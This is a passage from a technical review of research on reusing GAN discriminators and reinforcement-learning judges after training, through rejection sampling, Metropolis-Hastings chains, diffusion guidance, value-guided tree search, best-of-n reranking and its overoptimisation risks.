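Azadi and colleagues gave three possible reasons why useful information remained in the discriminator. Real networks have limited capacity and learn by adjusting weights, so the theory that predicts a constant score doesn't apply to them. Producing the right distribution may be harder than detecting a generator's errors. Developers may also stop training too early.

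Their own results count somewhat against the last reason. If the discriminator helped only because training was unfinished, fine-tuning should have reduced the benefit of rejection sampling. Instead, the gain in Inception Score rose from 9.1 points to 13.7, and the gain in FID stayed about the same. But the fine-tuning was short and slow, and much less than training to completion would require.

Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2021), in *Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs*, describe a more specific obstacle. A generator is a continuous function, so a small change in the noise vector produces a small change in the image. The noise vectors form a single connected cloud, so if the data consists of separate groups, some noise vectors must produce outputs that fall between the groups. In the 25-cluster test, the generator left stray points along the lines between neighbouring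 clusters.

Training can make these trails thinner, but no continuous generator that covers several separate clusters can remove them. The discriminator can give the stray points low scores, and rejection sampling can then discard them. Here the discriminator contains information that its generator could never use, much as in Farnia and Ozdaglar's game, where the generator's output was always too spread out. It is less certain how much this matters for photographs, because nobody knows how cleanly real images fall into separate groups.

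### Comparing images in a chain

Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, found a way to avoid both M and γ. Their sampler always holds one current image, x. It draws a new image, x′, and switches to it with probability

min(1, r(x′)/r(x))

where r is the density ratio, D/(1 − D). After a fixed number of draws, usually 640, the sampler outputs the image it holds at that point. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution when only ratios of probabilities are available.

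In the two-outcome example, when the sampler holds a B, the generator offers an A 80% of the time. The sampler accepts a quarter of those offers, so it switches to A 20% of the time. When the sampler holds an A, the generator offers a B 20% of the time and the sampler always accepts. The two switching rates are equal, so in the long run the sampler holds each outcome half the time, as it should.

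Turner and colleagues objected that the constant γ makes rejection sampling draw from the wrong distribution even when the discriminator is perfect. In their one-dimensional example, the generator almost never produced one of the data's four clusters. Their sampler recovered that cluster, except at its far edge, while rejection sampling with γ left it out.

Both methods need accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking. If only 70% of images with a score of 0.9 are real, the true ratio of real to generated images is 2.3, but the sampler uses 9 and so favours those images almost four times as strongly as it should. Turner and colleagues tested 60 saved discriminators with a statistic that should stay within about ±3.35 if the probabilities are accurate. It ranged from −78 to 49 for the raw scores, and from −2.9 to 3.6 after they corrected the scores using a held-out 10% of the training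 images.

The experiments used DCGAN, an early image GAN. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, its Inception Score rose from 2.88 to 3.11 with the raw discriminator and to 3.38 with the corrected one, so the correction produced a little over half of the gain. Rejection sampling with corrected scores reached 3.07. The paper also reports gains on CelebA, but the Inception Score means little there because it is higher when images span many object classes, and CelebA contains only faces.

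In a more convincing but very small test, five people labelled images from Progressive GAN, a much stronger model of faces, as acceptable or warped. The test compared 16 images from the plain generator with 16 from the sampler. In five cases only the plain generator's image was warped, and in none was only the sampler's warped.

That improvement required hundreds of draws from the generator for each image, although most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came within the first 100. *Metropolis-Hastings view on variational inference and adversarial training* (2018) applied a similar sampler to four GANs, including BigGAN, and reported gains for all of them while accepting about 10% of draws. BigGAN's discriminator had memorised its training data, and the experimenters had to retrain its last layer before using it. Even so, the gains suggest that such a discriminator can still help to choose among generated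 images.

### Correcting an image instead of rejecting it

Rejection wastes the computation spent on discarded images, and it uses the discriminator's score but not its gradient. Three methods use the gradient after training to improve individual images without changing the generator's weights.

Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, adjust the noise vector. If rejection sampling accepts noise vectors in proportion to e^d(G(z)), the accepted vectors have a density proportional to p₀(z)e^d(G(z)), where p₀ is the distribution from which the noise normally comes. Their method samples from that density directly. It gives each noise vector an energy,

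E(z) = −log p₀(z) − d(G(z))

and then repeatedly takes a small step towards lower energy and adds fresh noise:

z′ = z − (ε/2)∇E(z) + √ε n

Here ε sets the size of the step and n is random Gaussian noise. The discriminator's term pushes z towards images with higher scores, while log p₀(z) keeps z among the noise vectors the generator was trained on. The added noise keeps the samples from all ending up at the same few high-scoring images.

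On the 25 clusters, this method raised the share of good points to 98%, compared with 90% for rejection sampling. With DCGAN on CIFAR-10, the Inception Score reached 3.68. The method also raised the Inception Score of SNGAN, a better generator, from 8.22 to 9.09 and lowered its FID from 21.7 to 15.42, the largest improvement in FID among these experiments. Even without the method, SNGAN's Inception Score is more than twice that of DCGAN with the best sampling method.

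The method can't recover a kind of image the generator can't produce, as Che and colleagues acknowledge. Each step also requires a forward and a backward pass through both networks.

*Discriminator optimal transport* (2019) shifts each sample a short distance in the direction that raises its discriminator score, without adding noise. According to figures that Che and colleagues collected, it raised the Inception Score of a version of SAGAN on CIFAR-10 from 7.85 to 8.50 and lowered its FID from 21.53 to 19.71. On ImageNet, the Inception Score of another GAN rose only from 36.23 to 37.29. Che and colleagues object that the samples must stay close to their starting points, and that the method would not recover the data distribution even with a perfect discriminator.

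Liu, Kothari and Alahi (2019), in *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks*, change the values at a middle layer of the generator, usually over 16 to 50 steps. This can produce images outside the generator's normal range, which changing the noise vector cannot do. It also works for models such as CycleGAN, which can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. Rejection is no use there because CycleGAN gives only one output for each photograph. In their examples, the corrections mostly changed the zebra's stripes and left the background alone.

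But following the ordinary discriminator's gradient often made images worse. On handwritten digits, it failed to remove small flaws and added noise. Liu and colleagues had to keep training the discriminator on the corrected images, so that it learned to recognise the faults its gradient introduced. The digits then improved. A similar failure happens on a larger scale when a generator trains against a frozen discriminator. Rejection sampling is less prone to this problem because it only selects from images the generator can already produce.

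Their experiments also include a case where longer training hurts. The data had eight clusters, two of which contained 90% of the points. After 1,000 training steps, the generator produced many bad points and missed some clusters. After 9,000 steps, nearly all its points were good, but it had lost most of its variety. Applied to the early generator, rejection sampling and Metropolis–Hastings sampling removed most of the bad points but did not restore the correct mix. Collaborative sampling, followed by a rejection step, recovered all eight clusters with good quality. So although further training was the better choice for SAGAN, it isn't for a run that is heading for mode collapse.

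### Fidelity, variety and cost

Most of these papers rely on the Inception Score or FID, which either combine fidelity and variety or largely ignore one of them. Issenhuth and colleagues measured fidelity and variety separately, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. They also timed how long each method took to produce an image on the same graphics processor.

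They included their own method, latent reweighting, which trains a small extra network to predict from a noise vector alone how good the resulting image will be. The network assigns each vector a weight w(z), with an average of about 1 and a maximum of about m, and the sampler accepts the vector with probability w(z)/m. Because this happens before the generator runs, a rejected draw takes almost no computation. A second version then adjusts the accepted vectors to increase their weights.

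The table gives results for StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches. "Resampling" means drawing a batch of images and picking one with probability proportional to its density ratio. Issenhuth and colleagues used it to represent rejection and Metropolis–Hastings sampling too, since they saw no significant difference between the three.

| Method | Precision | Recall | FID | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
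| Generator alone | 55.6 | 62.4 | 6.91 | 11.7 |
| Resampling | 60.5 | 58.1 | 7.36 | 130.0 |
| Discriminator optimal transport | 67.4 | 48.3 | 6.85 | 196.7 |
| Latent reweighting | 63.3 | 57.7 | 6.31 | 16.2 |
| Latent reweighting with adjustment | 72.6 | 43.2 | 6.27 | 43.2 |

Every method raised precision and lowered recall, and the methods that raised precision most also lowered recall most. The same happened with Progressive GAN on faces. Resampling also made FID worse on both datasets, which conflicts with the improvements that Azadi and colleagues reported for SAGAN. This may be because SAGAN made many poor images, so the benefit of discarding them outweighed the loss of variety, while StyleGAN2 made fewer. The resampling test also left out the score correction that had accounted for much of the gain in the Metropolis–Hastings experiments.

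With a perfect density ratio, rejection sampling would not have to trade recall for precision. In the two-outcome example, it makes the output more varied, because the generator produced B too rarely. Recall fell here because real discriminators don't measure the ratio correctly. Suppose the generator can draw churches with spires, but always with a faint flaw in the stone texture. A discriminator that detects the flaw will reject nearly all of them, even though they are the generator's only examples of that kind of church. Issenhuth and colleagues show the same effect in a simple two-dimensional test, where the generated points are close to the data but only partly overlap with it. Rejection sampling kept the points in the overlap and discarded about half of the generator's output.

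Truncation is the usual way to trade variety for fidelity and requires no extra computation, but neither the table nor the SAGAN results include it. Without that comparison, an increase in precision doesn't show that the discriminator contributed anything truncation could not. A fair test would be to adjust truncation until its recall matched each method's, then compare precision.

The methods differ widely in how long they take. Resampling took 11 times as long as the plain generator on churches and nearly 14 times as long on faces, while discriminator optimal transport took 17 and 19 times as long. With that much time, a developer could instead run a much larger generator, but these experiments don't test that comparison either. Latent reweighting, the fastest alternative to the plain generator in the table, took only 38% longer on churches and 25% longer on faces. It no longer needs the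 discriminator once its extra network is trained.

### How much of the gain comes from the old discriminator

These experiments seldom used a discriminator without changing it after GAN training. SAGAN trains its discriminator with a hinge loss, so the outputs aren't probabilities. Azadi and colleagues therefore added a layer on top of the discriminator and trained it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images.

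How much that layer matters depends on its input. If it received only the discriminator's final score, it could stretch or shift the scores but not reorder them, except by reversing the whole order, so the ranking came from the original discriminator. If it received the many features used to compute the score, it was in effect a new classifier built on old features. The paper describes a layer "on top of" the discriminator, which fits either design. The real images may also have included some that the discriminator had memorised, which would exaggerate the difference between real and generated images and might partly explain why 98.9% of the acceptance probabilities were so low.

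The other groups also adjusted the discriminator or its scores. Turner and colleagues corrected the scores with held-out data, and Liu and colleagues retrained the discriminator on corrected images. Issenhuth and colleagues trained theirs further alongside the new network. Che and colleagues state in their abstract that their method needs no additional training, but they did fine-tune the discriminator for ImageNet. Using these methods therefore requires keeping some real data as well as the discriminator's weights.

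None of these comparisons includes a discriminator trained from scratch against the same finished generator. That control would show whether the original discriminator's weights are valuable or merely save training time. Pathak and Dufour trained classifiers that suggest a new discriminator could detect a finished StyleGAN2's images very reliably, but they did not use the classifiers to select better images.

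Developers also need a way to tell whether a discriminator is good enough to use. Liu and colleagues point out that accurate probabilities aren't sufficient, because a discriminator that gives every image a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on an even mix of real and generated images but useless for choosing between them. They recommend the Brier score, the average squared difference between the discriminator's probability and the correct answer, which is 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones. On their eight-cluster data, the Brier score correlated at 0.77 with how closely Metropolis–Hastings sampling reproduced the correct mix, compared with only 0.07 for the statistic that Turner and colleagues used. This is a useful check to run before generating hundreds of draws per image, though the evidence for it comes from two-dimensional points, not images.

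### A negative result for text

A language model's temperature controls how strongly it favours likely words, and lowering it trades variety for quality. At a temperature of 1, the model follows its learned probabilities. At lower temperatures it chooses likely words more often, until at 0 it always writes the same text. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) used temperature to test whether text GANs were better than ordinary language models or were only giving up variety.

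Caccia and colleagues compared GANs with ordinary models, trained only to predict the next word, over a range of temperatures so that they could match models of similar variety. The ordinary models did better at every level of variety. On news text at a temperature of 0.8, the ordinary model scored 0.32 on a measure of how many five-word sequences also appear in real text, compared with 0.27 for LeakGAN, one of the strongest GANs in the test. The ordinary model's sentences also repeated each other less, scoring 0.41 on a measure of repetition compared with LeakGAN's 0.51. Caccia and colleagues gave their own GAN six times as many trials to find good settings as the ordinary model, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain the result.

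This is mainly evidence about training with a discriminator. The paper addresses keeping one after training in only one sentence, in an appendix, which reports that rejection sampling with a discriminator's score "did not provide any additional insights". The sentence gives no figures, so it is only weak evidence that the method fails for text.

In a more informative experiment, Caccia and colleagues used no discriminator and instead rejected sentences to which the language model itself assigned a low probability. This gave a slightly better balance of quality and variety than lowering the temperature, although the time needed grew exponentially as the threshold became stricter. An image GAN can't do the same because it has no practical way to compute the probability of its own images, so its discriminator supplies a score it would otherwise lack. This difference may partly explain why discriminators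 helped with images and not with text, but all these text models date from the late 2010s and are far weaker than current ones. The reward models used with later language models also estimate what people prefer, which a language model's own probabilities don't measure.

### A new discriminator for a finished diffusion model

Diffusion models generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. They normally train without a discriminator. In *Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a discriminator after the diffusion model was trained and used it to correct each step.

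At every step, a diffusion model estimates which small change would make the noisy image more probable. In mathematical terms, this is the gradient of log p_gen(x). The gradient for the real data differs from it by the gradient of the log density ratio:

∇log p_data(x) = ∇log p_gen(x) + ∇log(p_data(x)/p_gen(x))

The discriminator provides the last term, because its raw score, d(x), is the log density ratio. With the best possible discriminator, the correction would be exact. The generator doesn't change while the discriminator trains, so training is stable and quick and avoids the cycling of a GAN. The discriminator also can't be out of date, since it learns to detect the faults of the finished model.

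On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, the combined system reached an FID of 1.83 and a recall of 0.64. Real validation images scored 1.68 and 0.66, so the system came close to matching them, and its recall suggests that it lost little variety. These scores are for the diffusion model and discriminator together and don't measure the discriminator's contribution separately. The experiment supports using a discriminator after the generator is trained, but the discriminator was new, so the result gives no reason to keep a discriminator from the generator's training. *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) studies the same method.

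Some newer image generators may also come with a discriminator that researchers could test this way. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* that diffusion models have replaced GANs as the dominant way to generate high-quality images, but are slow because they run a large network at every step. One remedy is adversarial distillation, which trains a "student" model to need only one or a few steps. A discriminator learns to tell the student's images from real ones or from the original model's, and the student learns to fool it. Like SAGAN's, this discriminator has trained against the model that users will run. The experiments above all used generators from 2022 or earlier, so they can't show whether a discriminator left over from distillation would be as useful.

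## Language model experiments: the judge kept after reinforcement learning

Mathematics problems have correct answers, so researchers can check directly whether a judge improves a language model's output, without relying on measures like FID. A fair test uses candidates from the finished policy that the judge helped to train. Training has already made that policy produce fewer responses that the judge scores poorly, and perhaps more that the judge overrates. A gain on another model's candidates shows only that the judge can recognise good answers in general.

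Three studies reused a judge on outputs from the policy it had helped train, and this nearly always raised their measured quality. But for problems with short answers, a simple vote among the same samples gives much of the same benefit.

### Tree search with a value network

The value network in PPO scores unfinished responses, and developers usually delete it or leave it out of the release. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) used it to steer the policy token by token. PPO-MCTS, as the technique is called, relies on Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method used in the AlphaGo programs.

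Before choosing each token, the method builds a tree whose root is the text so far and whose branches are possible next tokens. It then repeats four steps, between 10 and 50 times depending on the task:

1. **Select.** Start at the root and keep following the branch with the highest value of the formula below, until you reach a text that the search hasn't evaluated.
2. **Expand.** Use the policy to list the most likely next tokens for that text.
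3. **Evaluate.** Use the value network to predict the text's final reward.
4. **Back up.** Update the average values and visit counts along the path back to the root.

The formula in the first step is

Q(s, a) + c · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′))

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated reward from adding token a to text s, and p(a|s) is the policy's probability for that token. N(s) and N(s′) count the visits to the text before and after the token is added, and c sets how much the search explores. After the last repetition, the method favours the token with the most visits.

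In one example from the paper, the policy had to write a positive continuation of "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one". The policy alone ranked "bad" first as the next word, while the search chose "person". Suppose, for illustration, that c is 8 and the root has 16 visits. If "bad" has a probability of 0.6, an estimated reward of −0.5 and 12 visits, the formula gives 0.98. If "person" has a probability of 0.1, an estimated reward of 0.8 and 3 visits, it gives 1.6. The search therefore tries "person" next, although the policy gives it only a sixth of the probability of "bad".

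Q also includes the KL penalty from training, and computing that penalty requires the reference policy. A developer without the reference policy can leave the penalty out, but Liu and colleagues warn that this increases the risk of exploiting the judge's errors. Some PPO programs rescale the rewards or adjust the penalty's strength during training, and developers often lose the final settings. Anyone who plans to search later should save those settings as well as the value network.

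### What the search gained

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, always using the policy trained alongside the value network. In the most detailed test, a policy built on GPT-2-large had to continue a negative prompt with positive text, or the reverse. The table shows results for positive text. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

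| Method | Success rate (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Model before PPO | 22.59 | 3.50 |
| Policy after 100 PPO steps | 52.44 | 3.57 |
| Best of 50, chosen by the value network | 51.47 | 3.56 |
| Best of 50, chosen by the reward model | 72.16 | 3.58 |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.00 | 3.80 |
| Tree search with the value network | 86.72 | 3.42 |
| Policy after 500 PPO steps | 75.50 | 3.87 |
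| Policy after 1,000 PPO steps | 86.34 | 4.12 |
| 500 PPO steps, then tree search with the value network | 96.16 | 3.72 |

The search raised the success rate of the same policy by 34 percentage points for positive text and by 26 points for negative text (from 65.28% to 91.09%). However, the reward in training came from a sentiment classifier, and Liu and colleagues call that reward the final objective. The success rates were therefore probably measured with the same classifier that was used to train the policy.

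Human raters also found that the search improved sentiment, but they rated its text as less relevant to the prompt. They found the search's text more positive in 49% of comparisons and the plain policy's in 27%. For negative text, the search won by 47% to 29%. On relevance, the plain policy won by 44% to 37% for positive text and by 50% to 30% for negative text. The automatic measures did not show this loss of relevance.

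In a test on toxic language, the search lowered the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt by 34% on average, from 0.188 to 0.124. Raters judged the search's text less toxic in 27% of comparisons and the plain policy's text less toxic in 19%.

The gains on the other two tasks were smaller. For a chatbot built on LLaMA-7B, the search's win rate in human comparisons was 5 points higher than the plain policy's, and the average reward rose only from 1.72 to 1.75. In the last task, the policy wrote facts to help another model answer common-sense questions. That model's accuracy was 55.07% without the facts, 58.69% with the policy's facts and 59.11% with the search's. Steering may work best when the goal is a single narrow property of the text, such as its sentiment.

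### Search, reranking and longer training

The value network did not help choose among finished texts. Its pick from 50 samples succeeded slightly less often than a single sample, while the reward model's pick succeeded 20 points more often. This is probably because PPO trains the value network only on unfinished text, so its output after the final token isn't tied to the actual reward. The reward model is limited on unfinished text, because it normally learns from complete texts. Using it in place of the value network lowered the search's success rate from 86.72% to 81.00%. On the chatbot task, the same change brought the average reward to 1.70, slightly below that of the policy without search.

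Developers should therefore keep the reward model if they want to rerank finished responses, and the value network if they want to steer unfinished ones.

With 50 repetitions per token, Liu and colleagues estimate that the search is about 100 times slower than ordinary sampling if the two networks are the same size. Reusing parts of the tree for the next token saves some of this time. Best-of-50 with a judge of the same size also needs about 100 times the computation, since the policy generates 50 texts and the judge processes them all. The search therefore did better than reranking with roughly the same amount of computation.

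For a service that handles many requests, longer training takes less compute overall than search because it is done only once. After 1,000 steps, the policy alone nearly matched the search on the 100-step policy, though its text was less fluent. For negative text, the policy's success rate after 500 steps was 83.63%, 7 points lower than the search's, with about the same fluency.

The search also helped policies that were trained for longer. It raised the 500-step policy from 75.50% to 96.16%, and the 1,000-step policy from 86.34% to 96.16%. In all three cases, it eliminated between 70% and 85% of the remaining failures. Liu and colleagues report no human ratings for the longer-trained policies, so part of that improvement may be text that the classifier scores as positive but people would not. The continuations were also at most 20 tokens long and came from a model tiny by current standards.

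### Judges learned from example solutions

Much of the newer work on reasoning uses GRPO, which has no value network to keep after training. Two methods from 2025 instead train a judge during reinforcement learning, much as a GAN trains a discriminator, and then reuse it to choose among answers. Both use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge to estimate whether the reasoning in a solution is sound. A judge that only had to separate expert solutions from the policy's could do so by recognising the experts' style. To prevent this, they also used the policy's solutions as good examples when those reached the expert's answer. The bad examples were the policy's other solutions and expert solutions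 with errors added.

Fanconi and colleagues trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), mixed exam questions (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason). The judge scored either the last token of each solution, every 15th token or every token, which gave 27 combinations. The reranking candidates appear to come from the policies trained alongside the judges, since a randomly chosen candidate's accuracy matches the trained policy's in nearly every case.

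Choosing the best of 16 samples improved accuracy in 26 of the 27 combinations. The median gain was 2.5 percentage points, with a range from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 17.4. Many of the individual gains are within the margin of error, typically 2 or 3 points, but gains this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance.

Reranking gave the largest gain on a policy that had trained badly. Trained with judge scores on every token, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4% on GSM8K, and reranking raised this to 55.7%. The same model reached 70.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on expert solutions, and 85.8% when trained with a judge score on only the last token. Reranking therefore recovered little more than a third of the accuracy lost by scoring every token instead of only the last. For the three GSM8K policies trained with last-token scores, reranking added between 1.5 and 3.0 points.

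A further experiment with a 3-billion-parameter policy shows that a judge can become more useful for reranking after training without becoming better at training the policy. When the judge learned only to separate expert solutions from the policy's, the policy reached 31% on GSM8K and reranking added 4 points. When the judge's training also took the final answers into account, these figures rose to 56% and 8 points. Adding the deliberate errors left the policy's accuracy at 56–58% but increased the gain from reranking to as much as 18 points.

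Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether their judges could locate a single arithmetic error inserted into a correct solution. The Llama-based judge's score dropped most within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. But these errors resembled the ones used to train the judge, so natural mistakes may be harder to find. A confidence threshold would also be a poor way to decide which answers to accept, because the judges' confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 2 to 51 percentage points, depending on the judge and the dataset.

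### Reusing a step-by-step judge

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, trained a judge to score each step of a solution. It compares correct solutions that the policy found earlier with the policy's current attempts, so it needs no human labels for individual steps. For each step, the discriminator calculates

D = e^f / (e^f + π)

where f is a learned score and π is the policy's probability of writing that step. The reward is log(D/(1 − D)), which simplifies to f − log π.

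Unlike an ordinary discriminator, the score network f in this design would still contain information about which steps are common in correct solutions even if the policy came to match the stored solutions exactly. The best D would then be one half everywhere and every reward would be zero, as in a perfectly trained GAN, but f would equal log π.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these step rewards and the correctness of the final answer, weighted equally. They compared this with three other ways of training the same model. Two used fixed process reward models, and the third, PRIME, calculated rewards from the ratio of two language models' probabilities, much as DPO's implicit reward does. They then apparently paired each policy with the judge used to train it. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and MATH500, a set of 500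 competition problems.

| Judge used in training and selection | Policy alone (%) | With best-of-n (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, fixed | 46.9 | 53.3 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1 process reward model, fixed | 50.7 | 57.6 | 6.9 |
| PRIME | 50.2 | 55.6 | 5.4 |
| AIRL-S | 55.3 | 61.3 | 6.0 |

The policy trained with AIRL-S was the best both alone and with selection, but it gained no more from its judge than the other policies did from theirs. The fixed judge evidently remained useful for selection here even after the policy was trained against it. PRIME's result also supports the theoretical prediction that a ratio of two policies can replace a separate reward model.

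These gains come from judging and voting together, which is the paper's default method. It gives each solution the score of its worst step, adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, and returns the answer with the highest total. On MATH500, this worked better than returning the solution with the highest score. Jin and colleagues report that selection with their judge clearly beat majority voting on AMC and MATH500, so the judge did contribute. The AIME gain is weak evidence, since the rise from 26.7% to 30.0% is one problem out of 30.

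### Whether the original judge is the best one to keep

Another experiment by Jin and colleagues can be used to compare a policy's original judge with newer ones. The policy was Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, which an earlier project had trained with PPO, using step scores from a process reward model. Jin and colleagues drew 64 solutions per problem from this policy and used four judges to choose among them.

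| Judge | AMC (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, single answer | 7.2 | 28.6 |
| Math-Shepherd's own process reward model | 20.7 | 42.2 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 21.8 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1 process reward model | 23.0 | 44.2 |
| AIRL-S | 24.1 | 46.6 |

The Math-Shepherd judge, presumably the one used to train the policy, raised accuracy by more than 13 points on both tests. The other three judges did better, which may be because they are stronger models. The Math-Shepherd judge was built on the older Mistral-7B. The table also has no row for majority voting, which may account for much of the improvement.

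Fanconi and colleagues found something similar when they reranked 16 GSM8K solutions from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. A judge trained alongside a reinforcement-learning version of that model added 8.3 points, while judges of the same design trained alongside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B added 12.1 and 13.0. The Qwen2.5-7B judge had no advantage, although none of the three had been used to train the fine-tuned model.

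A developer who replaces an old reward model or verifier with a better one may therefore lose nothing. There is more reason to keep the original value network, because its predictions depend on which policy will finish the text. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the value network guided search better than the reward model did, which is consistent with this. But their comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from matching the policy, because the value network had also trained on unfinished text and the reward model hadn't.

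### Majority voting with the same samples

Fanconi and colleagues compared their judges with majority voting only on samples from models fine-tuned on expert solutions, not from policies that the judges had trained. They tested best-of-n and a weighted vote, in which each solution's vote counts in proportion to the judge's score. The table shows the gains for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, using the judge that scored only the last token. A single answer from this model was right 70.1% of the time.

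| Samples | Majority vote (points) | Judge's top choice (points) | Weighted vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.3 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 3 | +7.5 | +8.1 | +9.2 |
| 5 | +10.9 | +9.9 | +12.3 |
| 8 | +13.0 | +10.5 | +13.9 |
| 16 | +15.6 | +11.3 | +16.4 |

With two samples, voting is nearly useless because any disagreement is a tie. The judge did better in all 18 combinations of policy, judge and dataset. With 16 samples, the judge's top choice beat the majority vote in only 5 of the 18. The weighted vote beat the majority vote in 15, but its average advantage was only 0.8 points.

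A single inaccurate score can change the answer best-of-n returns, but it rarely changes the result of a weighted vote. If nine correct solutions each score 0.6 and one wrong solution scores 0.9, best-of-n returns the wrong answer, while the weighted vote returns the correct one by 5.4 to 0.9.

Even the weighted vote's small advantage depends on ignoring the judge's computation. These judges were built on language models about as large as the policies, so scoring a solution takes about as much arithmetic as writing it. A plain vote can therefore use 16 samples for the computation that a weighted vote spends on 8. When the two methods were compared this way, the plain vote won in 11 of the 18 combinations. The comparison favours the judge if speed matters more than total computation, because the judge can read all of a solution's tokens in parallel, while the policy has to write them one at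 a time.

Replacing the judge with the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's own probabilities takes less compute, but it helped little. Choosing the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability, out of 16 samples, added only 0.8 points on GSM8K.

For short answers, a judge is therefore most useful when there is time for only a few samples. With strong reasoning models, even process reward models can do worse than majority voting. This comparison doesn't apply to essays and conversations, because majority voting doesn't work on them.

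### When more samples make the answer worse

Selection can raise the reward even of a perfectly trained policy, but drawing more samples increases the risk of overoptimisation, because it favours responses at the very top of the judge's ranking. If a policy's responses all have different scores and no single response is very likely, best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by

n · F^(n−1)

where F is the share of the policy's responses that score lower. With 16 samples, a response that outscores 99% of the others becomes about 14 times as likely. One that outscores 99.9% becomes nearly 200 times as likely with 256 samples. Any mistake the judge makes about those rare, top-scoring responses then has a large effect on what users see.

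Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, built a simulation that shows the effect clearly. A policy gives one of 16 decent answers 96% of the time and one of 8 poor answers 4% of the time. The decent answers have a true quality of 0.55 to 0.85, the poor ones 0.05 to 0.25. The judge scores the decent answers correctly but overrates every poor one by 0.65, so the two best-rated answers are both poor. The outcome for different numbers of samples follows from these settings:

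| Samples | Selected answers that are poor | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.68 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.75 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.29 |

With 8 samples, the judge usually picks one of the best decent answers, which more than makes up for its mistakes. With 256, the samples almost always include a poor answer that the judge rates above every decent one. The judge's average score for the chosen answer keeps rising as the number of samples grows, so it doesn't reveal that quality has started to fall.

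Schweisthal and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 GSM8K test problems from three small language models and selected among them with OASST-RM-2.1, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. As the number of candidate answers grew, the selected answers' scores kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. For Qwen3.5-4B, the strongest of the three models, accuracy was highest without selection, and choosing from 256 answers lowered it by 1.5 percentage points.

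None of the three policies had been trained against this reward model, so the result shows the danger of a weak judge, not of one that the policy has learned to exploit. An exploited judge is in principle more dangerous. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain a trick that the judge rates above everything else. Best-of-16 then selects a response with the trick about 15% of the time. If training against the judge has raised the share to 9%, best-of-16 selects one about 78% of the time.

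In the mathematics experiments, results improved when judges chose among their own policies' answers, even for the badly trained Qwen2.5-7B. But Fanconi and colleagues had kept updating their judge, and Jin and colleagues' method also rewarded correct final answers. None of these studies included the harder test of having a frozen judge choose among responses from a policy that had collapsed when trained against it, such as the policy that wrote excessively long answers to imitate GPT-5-Chat.

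A developer can guard against overoptimisation by using data on true quality to choose n in best-of-n sampling. Schweisthal and colleagues do this with a log of one response per prompt, each checked for correctness. For each prompt, they draw further, unchecked responses to find where the logged response ranks by the judge's score. They then give the logged response the weight it would have under best-of-n. To estimate true quality for each n, they average over prompts and apply a correction based on predicted quality. The method does not need the policy's probabilities.

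With the OASST judge, choosing the n with the highest estimate lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy in 73% of repeated trials and reduced it by 0.82 points on average over all trials. A more cautious rule selects among several samples only if the lower end of a confidence interval shows an improvement, and otherwise uses a single response. This rule lowered accuracy in 14% of trials and reduced it by 0.19 points on average.

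Even this check needs a lot of labelled data when n is large. At n = 256, the 3,973 checked responses had an effective sample size of only about 25, because few of them ranked high enough for best-of-256 to select.

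## Experiments that move the judge's knowledge into the generator

Choosing the best of several samples multiplies the computation needed for every answer, and the user must wait until the judge has scored them all. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) rules the method out for live voice conversations because the system can't start speaking before every candidate is complete. Several groups have tried to do this extra work once, during training, so that the generator's first attempt is the kind of answer the judge would have selected.

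If this works, the separate judge can be removed in two ways. Either training has changed what the generator produces and nothing checks the output afterwards, or the generator checks its own output by ranking its samples or correcting its drafts. Self-checking leaves one less model to store, but it still takes extra compute on every run, and the generator may miss the same mistakes it tends to make.

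### Distilling best-of-n into a single sample

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling. By the earlier formula, best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n · F^(n−1), where F is the share of responses that score lower. When n is 8, a median response becomes a sixteenth as likely. Distillation changes the policy's weights until its single samples have these new probabilities.

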